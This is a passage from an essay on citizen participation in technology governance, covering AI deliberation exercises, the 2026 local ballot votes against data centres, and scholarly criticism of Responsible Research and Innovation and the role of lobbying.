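| EU panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | About 150 people, by lot | A strategy due within months | The strategy took up the citizens' principles |
| UK People's Panel, 2023 | 11 people, by lot | None | None clear |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for training a model | One added principle in 2024 |
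| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 people, mostly from random text messages | Standards for testing AI, with a fraud bill in preparation | Talks with companies; overlap with the fraud law |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people, by lot | The EU's strategic agenda | None clear |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people | The Model Spec | Some changed passages |
| California, 2026 | Volunteers, then a lottery among them | None in particular | A report to state leaders |

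The exercises closest to a decision had the clearest effects, as with biotechnology. The company cases fit this pattern because the people who asked the question could edit the document themselves. None of the seven exercises clearly stopped a government or company from doing something it wanted to do.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. The count is CNBC's, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The exception was Harwood in North Dakota, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried most about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

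Voters' choices depended on whether a measure restricted or supported data centres. They approved 27 of the 28 restrictions and rejected all 13 measures that would have helped the industry, according to the lobbying firm's tracker that Montminy (2026) presents in *Data Centers on the Ballot*.

These votes had powers that no dialogue has. Residents could start them without the consent of a ministry or a council, and in a September count, 31 of 38 measures had come from citizens' petitions. Most of the measures bound the authorities, and some bind later ones too. According to the magazine Governing, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban that later city councils cannot overturn. A citizens' panel could have recommended the same ban, but the next council could have ignored it. The developer had withdrawn in March, before the vote.

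Yet a vote can also come too late. Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning rules in 2025 to admit data centres and gave the property company Prologis a zoning certificate that December. In November 2026 about 80 per cent of voters banned data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power, while Prologis was building a 250-megawatt one. Giella (2026) reports in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* that the company sued the city nine days after the vote, arguing that the ban cannot undo permits on which it had already spent more than 42 million dollars. The residents have the clearer mandate, but the courts may side with the company. The case illustrates the cost of late control that Collingridge described, and a dialogue before the 2025 zoning change would have been cheaper for everybody.

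Ballots also give voters few choices. Voters in Trenton could accept or reject a 25-megawatt limit, but could not propose that a larger centre pay for its own power lines or use less water. Officials learn how people voted, but not what would have changed their minds. A panel can work out such conditions, as the imaginary one on triage software did, and can include people who cannot vote on the measure, such as residents of the next town, which may get the data centre instead.

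Mahoney's figure of 77 per cent of voters against data centres is a poor guide to national opinion. It comes from places where somebody had forced a vote or a council had called one, and petitions tend to succeed where many people are already angry. A ballot can also be as weakly tied to policy as a panel, since 10 of the 50 local measures on data centres in 2026 were only advisory. In Bloomington, Illinois, for example, voters told officials whether they wanted a pause, but the decision remained with the officials.

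None of the ballot measures on data centers set rules for AI itself, such as whether a chatbot may advise children or whether an employer may let software dismiss people. They concerned buildings, and an AI model works the same way wherever its computers are. If enough towns refuse data centers, companies will have to build more slowly or elsewhere, which would affect the technology indirectly. The votes also have political influence. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction, and that groups close to the AI industry spent millions on the elections with little success.

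Voting and deliberation can also work together. Oregon's citizen panels on ballot measures would suit votes on data centres well, because residents have to weigh tax revenue, electricity prices and legal risks within a few weeks.

### Can a panel keep up?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that AI is developing so quickly that governments may fall behind. A panel could fall behind too, because the systems it discusses may be out of date before it reports. The panel on virtual worlds had a related problem. The Commission chose the subject in 2022, when the metaverse was fashionable, but ChatGPT came out that November, and by the time the citizens met, most public attention had moved to AI that writes text.

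In Taiwan, though, the deliberation was the quickest part of the process, and a shorter assembly would not have brought the rules in sooner. The organisers held their expert meeting in early February 2024 and the assembly, which took an afternoon, in March. The cabinet approved the fraud bill in May, and the act took effect on 31 July, according to *Taiwan*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Ministry of Digital Affairs then had to define which platforms the act covered, and it published its criteria on 16 September (*The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms*, 2024). The platforms submitted their plans in May 2025, and their first transparency reports were due that December, 21 months after the assembly.

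The choice of question matters more than the length of the panel. Advice on how a particular model should answer medical questions may be useful only until the next model, but advice on who should pay when such an answer harms a patient, or on who may order a company to withdraw a system, will probably still be useful after several generations of models. California's respondents and the parliamentary committee in London both asked for companies to take more responsibility for harm, a demand that does not depend on what the latest system can do. Legislators need lasting advice because they cannot rewrite a law every few months, while a company that revises its own document can use advice that dates quickly.

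Faster formats have different drawbacks. In Taiwan, the largest change of opinion concerned a proposal to make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Support fell from about 83 per cent of participants before the discussion to 56 per cent afterwards, a change that an ordinary survey would have missed. One afternoon was enough to reveal this, but participants had no time to write a better proposal and could only score the ones that the organisers had prepared.

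Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, makes this objection to online platforms in general. Many limit people to brief contributions without real exchange, and he calls the result an "engineers' democracy" that produces improved surveys. He adds that deliberative polls do not let citizens write proposals together, a task he considers much harder. Reber helps direct a project developing AI tools for citizen participation, so he has a stake in a different approach. He admits that the evaluation of citizen participation is still at an early stage, and this applies to the slower formats he prefers as much as to the faster ones.

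Speed also makes cheating easier. Anyone can now use AI to write thousands of plausible comments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose California branch is a partner of Engaged California, warns that AI can "manufacture the appearance of citizen voice". Open questionnaires are the most vulnerable. The risk is much lower when organisers choose participants by lot and see their faces, but this method is slower and costs more.

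Some researchers want to use AI agents to gather opinions on a larger scale, the subject of *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). Agents could help summarise a debate or find arguments that a panel has missed. If they stood in for people, they would at best predict what citizens would say. Good predictions might still improve decisions, but the citizens themselves would not have taken part.

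A standing panel would be a slower but sounder answer to the problem. Its members would learn the basics once, and officials could call them back for a weekend when a new kind of system appeared. East Belgium's Citizens' Council already keeps former participants involved in a similar way. However, members of a permanent panel gradually become experts and insiders, so organisers would need to replace some of them regularly.

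Other proposals would have citizens help decide how fast AI should develop. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, compares the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. The hunters all prefer a stag to a hare, but they can catch one only if everyone stays at their post, and each is tempted to chase a hare for fear that another will do so first. The hunters need confidence in one another, so Landemore and Tang want outside evaluators to check what the companies are doing and a witness whom every side can believe. For that witness, they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and of national governments.

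That independence might make the assembly credible in both Washington and Beijing, where neither government would trust a panel that the other had appointed. But no parliament or ministry has a duty to answer a body that belongs to no government. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, wants to make citizen deliberation central to existing international talks, which would give a panel a recipient for its recommendations. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. Governments there would still decide whether to listen, as they did at Bletchley Park, but the panel would at least have a place on the agenda.

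## Does participation share power or only win acceptance?

A ministry or a company can ask citizens for advice on a technology without giving up any control over it. Several scholars think participation in science often works this way, and some think RRI has made matters worse. People who worry about Europe's economy have nearly the opposite complaint, that participation already has too much power to delay things. Coenen and Grunwald's link to parliament would ease some of these objections and aggravate others.

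### Talk without politics

Van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, criticises RRI for focusing on discussion and fair procedure while neglecting power. RRI's supporters want stakeholders to respond to one another, but they rarely explain what should happen when interests collide. Somebody has to decide whom to invite, what counts as a good argument and when to end the discussion, and these choices favour some participants before anyone speaks. For example, a trade unionist who cares mainly about jobs enters a forum whose organisers already want ethical and social concerns to count for more than economic ones. Participants also have no authority to enforce their conclusions.

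Van Oudheusden's main evidence is NanoSoc, a Flemish project that began in 2006. Social scientists brought together researchers from two nanotechnology institutes, stakeholders and citizens, and asked them which developments were likely and which were desirable. They hoped to influence the institutes' research plans. Scientists and industry saw the project mainly as a way to influence policy, while the organisers often cared more about exploring different views. Some of those involved thought that citizens simply needed to learn more science. The organisers appealed for cooperation, but this did not resolve the conflicts. He concludes that NanoSoc had no tangible effect on strategic decisions at either institute, which the organisers accepted as a shortcoming. The project may still have influenced individual scientists, some of whom were enthusiastic, but nobody carried out a formal follow-up.

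Blok (2014), in *Look who's talking*, agrees that harmony is the wrong ideal but still defends dialogue. He starts from the paradox that a company or campaign group needs its own position to take part at all, so it can never be completely open to the others and will tend to choose partners whose interests suit it. He describes a Dutch animal protection group that had long seen the meat industry as part of the problem. The two sides nevertheless created a brand of more animal-friendly meat, without either having to adopt the other's values. The industry needed a price no more than 20 per cent above that of ordinary meat, and the campaigners needed a significant improvement in the animals' lives.

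Blok thinks even the theory behind this kind of bargain puts too much weight on harmony. He argues that a good dialogue makes participants more self-critical and may change their sense of who they are, whether or not they agree. This aim is more realistic than consensus, but it does little to solve the problem of power. For example, people who think nobody should eat meat had no part in the Dutch bargain, however self-critical the parties were.

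Bernard Reber has defended RRI as a continuation of deliberative democracy. If he is right, conflict does not count against RRI, because people who already agree have little need to give one another reasons. But a deliberative theory also sets a standard for discussion, and the NanoSoc project fell far below it.

Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021) go further to meet the criticism in *An unfinished journey?*. They ask whether RRI should always seek agreement, and suggest that it should also be a place for dissent and politics. This concession is notable because René von Schomberg wrote the definition that van Oudheusden criticised.

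Van Oudheusden wanted to tie RRI to formal representative politics three years before Coenen and Grunwald made their proposal. Unlike NanoSoc, a parliament has an accepted way to settle disputes that discussion has not resolved. Members vote, and the losers can campaign to reverse the result. But voting does not correct inequalities in the discussion that came before it.

### Who chooses the question?

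In the 1970s many scientists blamed opposition to nuclear power on public ignorance of its real risks. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, points out that by "real risks" these scientists meant the risk of death from a plant's routine emissions. Opponents were also thinking about waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons and civil liberties, so better knowledge of the emissions would not have answered their objections.

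Scientific institutions later renounced this "deficit model", but Wynne thinks they kept inventing new versions of it, in which the public lacked trust, did not understand that science cannot offer certainty, or failed to appreciate the benefits. Wynne accepts that people know little about science. In one survey in the 1990s, more than 30 per cent of Europeans appeared to believe that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. But he denies that such ignorance explains their opposition, and argues that blaming it gives institutions an excuse not to examine their own conduct. Public engagement can then become another attempt to correct the public's supposed deficits.

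One of Wynne's examples is the British government's 2004 ten-year plan for science, which promised early public debate so that scepticism would not hold back technologies that were ready for use. The plan offered to discuss their ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts, but not the purposes of the research. Wynne contrasts this with fieldwork in which researchers asked people open questions. Participants typically wanted institutions to admit that there would be surprises, plan for them, and answer for the interests and aims behind an innovation, rather than ban it or guarantee its safety.

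The plan is good evidence of what officials hoped to gain, but they cannot fully control what participants do. People in the SPICE workshops questioned the purpose of climate engineering, although the funder only had to decide whether to allow the test of a hose.

Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, offers a way to judge an exercise that does not depend on guessing its sponsor's motives. An exercise can close a subject down, by leading to a single verdict, or open it up, by showing several possible directions and what each would involve. He distinguishes four states of knowledge to explain why a single verdict is often misleading:

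- **Risk**: people are confident about both the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
- **Uncertainty**: they know the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities.
- **Ambiguity**: they disagree about what the outcomes mean or which ones matter.
- **Ignorance**: some outcomes have not occurred to anybody.

An analyst can multiply probabilities by outcomes and compare the results only under risk. Much of the argument about modified crops is a case of ambiguity, because one person uses "harm" to mean damage to health and another uses it to mean a farmer's dependence on a seed company. More data on health will not settle their dispute. Stirling adds that choices made under ignorance are hard to undo, since investment in one path takes resources from the others.

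Suppose a ministry asks a panel whether to approve a modified potato that resists blight, a disease that farmers control with fungicides. The panel can answer yes, no, or yes with conditions. If the ministry instead asks how farmers should deal with blight, the panel can compare the modified potato with conventional breeding guided by genetic markers, varieties that farmers help to breed, and changes in planting. It might report that the modified potato is best for those who want to cut fungicide use quickly, and that varieties farmers help to breed are better for those who want growers to control their own seed. Politicians would still have to choose, but they could no longer present the choice as purely scientific.

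None of this justifies leaving the matter to experts. Stirling (2008) argues in *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* that expert analysis and participation are equally vulnerable to sponsors who want a particular answer. A cost-benefit study that considered only the modified potato would be as narrow as a panel that did the same.

Strong RRI has a difficulty here, because the closer a panel is to a vote, the fewer alternatives it can usefully discuss. A committee voting on a bill prefers a short list of recommendations on that bill, and Coenen and Grunwald's advice to be "modest and focused" supports the same approach. A ministry could ask a broad question before drafting a bill and a narrow one afterwards, but that takes two exercises. Stirling expects open advice to clarify and even streamline political decisions. He may be too hopeful, because a minister who receives three options with reasons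 can still pick the one she already wanted, although she would at least have to defend it against the other two.

### Is innovation always the answer?

People can ask a broad question and still assume that the answer will be an invention. Blok and Lemmens (2015), in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, find four assumptions in the literature: that innovation is technological, that its value is mainly economic, that it is inherently good, and that the people discussing it can take one another's point of view as equals.

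Their agricultural example shows why the first two matter. A company can patent and sell a modified seed, but building a business on an ecological method such as a better crop rotation is much harder, so money goes to the seed. An RRI project may then make the seed safer and fairer without anyone asking whether the rotation would have been better. Von Schomberg's definition encourages this, because it refers to an innovation's "marketable products".

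Blok and Lemmens challenge the third assumption with Joseph Schumpeter's account of innovation as creative destruction, in which new products and methods ruin old firms and make skills worthless. Involving more people does not prevent such harm. Many stakeholders helped develop biofuels, which looked clean and renewable. But farmers switched to fuel crops and food prices rose, which hurt people in poorer countries most. Participants are also unequal, because a company knows more about its product than its critics do and often profits from that advantage. Future generations cannot take part at all.

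Owen and colleagues largely agree. They say that the early advocates of RRI wanted to challenge the assumption that innovation is good in itself, and that the European Commission abandoned this ambition. In 2013 the Commission set out four options for RRI, from no change to a binding legal initiative, and the one it adopted amounted to "improved business as usual". A new research commissioner arrived in 2015 with other priorities. All three were early advocates of RRI themselves, so they have an interest in blaming the Commission. But they admit that competitiveness and public acceptance were among the motives for the EU policies that led to RRI. They give the Covid-19 vaccine as an example of a good innovation, and they want people to ask what kind of innovation a society needs, and for whom.

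Blok and Lemmens also object, more radically, that it makes little sense to call anyone responsible for an innovation's effects if nobody can predict them. Collingridge's work suggests that responsibility can instead mean watching for mistakes and keeping them correctable. For example, a government cannot promise that biofuels will be harmless, but it can design subsidies that it can end cheaply if food prices rise.

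Parliament is in some ways a good place to question innovation itself, because it can refuse funding, as the Danish parliament did in 1987 for experiments on whole animals. But most bills reach parliament with their purpose already fixed. By the time members of the European Parliament received the Quantum Act, its aim was to strengthen a European industry, and a panel on its clauses would have had to work within that aim.

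### People nobody invited

Critics of official forums also argue that some of the most effective participation happens outside them. In *Which Way?*, Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) credit social movements, more than orderly policy debates, with some of the most significant changes of direction in science and technology. They doubt that nineteenth-century cities would have got their sewers without pressure from such movements. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) acknowledge that organised participation has had some successes, but write that it has often struggled to make science more responsive, just and equitable.

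The sewers are a case in which a movement won, and listing only victories would make protest look more effective than it is, just as listing only successful panels would for deliberation. Still, the criticism identifies a real gap. Bajmócy and Pataki (2022), in *Responsible research and innovation and the challenges of co-creation*, describe a forum on synthetic biology that its organisers had advertised as open and pluralistic. Protesters held up posters reading "Participating is accepting", made noise, read out a declaration and told the audience to go home. Like the activists who disrupted the French nanotechnology debate, they were not asking for a bigger role in the discussion. Bajmócy and Pataki conclude that RRI has no way of dealing with people who reject the forum and its rules.

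The problem may be partly insoluble. Van Oudheusden cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who argues that deliberation and activism belong to different and probably incompatible political cultures. Deliberation requires people to listen to the other side and doubt themselves, whereas activists gather people who agree and rouse them to act. Making campaigners listen politely for two weekends may therefore improve the deliberation but weaken their campaigning. This limits what Owen and colleagues' call for dissent within RRI can achieve, because protesters who accept the organiser's timetable give up much of what makes their action a protest.

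Officials can respond to protesters without recruiting them to a panel. The petition against the SPICE balloon mattered although its signatories were not on the project's review panel, and American residents forced votes on data centres without being invited to take part. Parliaments are well placed to respond because they already receive petitions, hear hostile witnesses and contain an opposition. A formal link with a representative panel creates a danger that a minister will dismiss a demonstration on the grounds that the panel has already spoken for the public. A committee can reduce this danger by hearing the protesters separately and letting them challenge the question put to the panel as well as its answer.

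### A weaker form of technology assessment?

Pierre Delvenne fears that RRI may weaken technology assessment. His *Responsible research and innovation as a travesty of technology assessment?* (2017) replies to Harro van Lente, Tsjalling Swierstra and Pierre-Benoît Joly, who had described RRI as the next step for technology assessment. Delvenne argues that technology assessment should bring into politics the tension between supporting innovation and admitting the damage it does, and that RRI absorbs this tension by promising innovation that is responsible from the start. In his view, RRI treats innovation as a good in itself and strong public resistance as the thing to avoid.

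He also objects to "co-responsibility", the idea that companies and citizens are jointly responsible for the outcome, because it implies that even people who lack the time, money or confidence have a duty to join the debate. Blok and Lemmens raise a related worry that campaign groups may have to share the blame for a product that turns out badly. In both cases, RRI shares responsibility more readily than power.

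Delvenne feared that technology assessment offices, which were struggling to survive, would turn to RRI for funds and become mere suppliers of impact assessments for policies that others had chosen. The worst has not happened. Germany's TAB is still busy, while RRI has almost disappeared from the EU's research programme. The Danish Board of Technology did lose its statutory role, but this happened before Horizon 2020 began, so RRI cannot explain it. Delvenne's fear about the content of the work is harder to dismiss, because an office that depends on project grants has to study what the funder wants.

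Technology assessment also shares some of the faults attributed to RRI. Van Oudheusden notes that in some places, including Flanders, people associate assessment offices with left-wing parties, although the offices present themselves as neutral. Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden write in *Making the invisible visible* that the values within technology assessment often remain hidden. Delvenne wants assessors to give up the claim to neutrality and take sides openly. That would be more honest, but an office that did so could lose its place in parliament. Members of the German parliament choose TAB's studies by consensus, and conservatives would have little reason to commission work from an office that had declared itself progressive.

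Coenen and Grunwald's proposal addresses half of this criticism. Strong RRI would rely on parliaments and so strengthen the institutions Delvenne wants to protect. But it would so closely resemble participatory technology assessment that he could fairly ask why it needs another name.

### Too slow for Europe?

The complaint that participation slows innovation dates back to at least 2012, when Stirling reported it. Stirling also cited a speech in which Alec Broers, then president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, spoke of a "race to advance technology". Stirling replied that a race has a single track but technology keeps branching, so people should ask which way to go as well as how fast.

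Economic anxiety has since made the complaint more influential. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission that Europe had fallen behind the United States and China in innovation and that its regulations burdened companies. The Commission made simplification a theme of its competitiveness compass in January 2025. The Quantum Act's exemption from public consultation and the proposal to abolish France's CNDP both came later that year. The argument is mostly about rules and permits, but participation suffers too because it takes time and its benefits are hard to prove.

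Participation can delay a project, and delay helped to end the SPICE test. In Taiwan and East Belgium, however, the long waits came after the citizens had finished their part. Nearly two years passed between the competitiveness compass and the proposed Quantum Act, enough time for a citizens' panel like the one on virtual worlds.

Supporters of participation often reply that early talks prevent expensive conflicts later, such as the one over Dutch patient records. This is plausible but selective, because nobody keeps a list of the projects that skipped consultation and met no opposition. A fair comparison would follow similar projects with and without participation and count delays and cancellations.

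Critics also complain that participation gives influence to organised minorities. This complaint is well founded for events anyone can join, such as GM Nation?, but much less so for panels chosen by lot.

When officials skip public consultation to save time, they still talk to companies, as they did about the Quantum Act. Consulting only the people they already know benefits the best-organised groups most. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals it considered urgent. One of them reduced companies' duties to report on sustainability, and campaign groups had complained that the Commission listened mainly to industry when drafting it.

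### Lobbyists follow decisions

A link to parliament gives powerful groups a reason to take an interest in a panel. Bajmócy and Pataki adopt the planning scholar Judith Innes's condition that consensus-building is honest only if no major party can get a satisfactory result by staying away. Most RRI exercises do not meet this condition. A software company that can lobby the minister directly has no need to join a weekend panel with sixteen residents. It has more to lose by ignoring the residents if a parliamentary committee has to consider their advice before voting.

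It may also try to influence them. Bajmócy and Pataki expect outside power relations to return, and people to become less willing to agree, as a discussion approaches practical results. Seskir and colleagues similarly warned about well-placed groups. So strong RRI weakens the criticism that forums are pointless but makes their inequality a more serious problem.

Members of a panel chosen by lot would be a poor target for lobbyists, because they are hard to identify in advance and go home afterwards. The people around the panel are easier to reach. A company can suggest a narrower question, recommend a friendly expert, comment on the briefing material, or wait until the panel has finished and then approach the committee. Organisers can deal with the first three tactics by letting opposing groups choose some of the witnesses and by publishing the briefing material before the panel meets.

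The last step is the hardest to control. Suppose the panel on triage software recommends that hospitals be required to publish the software's errors, and the manufacturer persuades the ministry to drop this requirement a week before the vote. A duty to give reasons would make the ministry explain the change, but the ministry could cite the cost to hospitals and leave out the manufacturer's role. The residents would learn who had asked for the change only if the ministry also had to disclose its meetings and the amendments outsiders had proposed.
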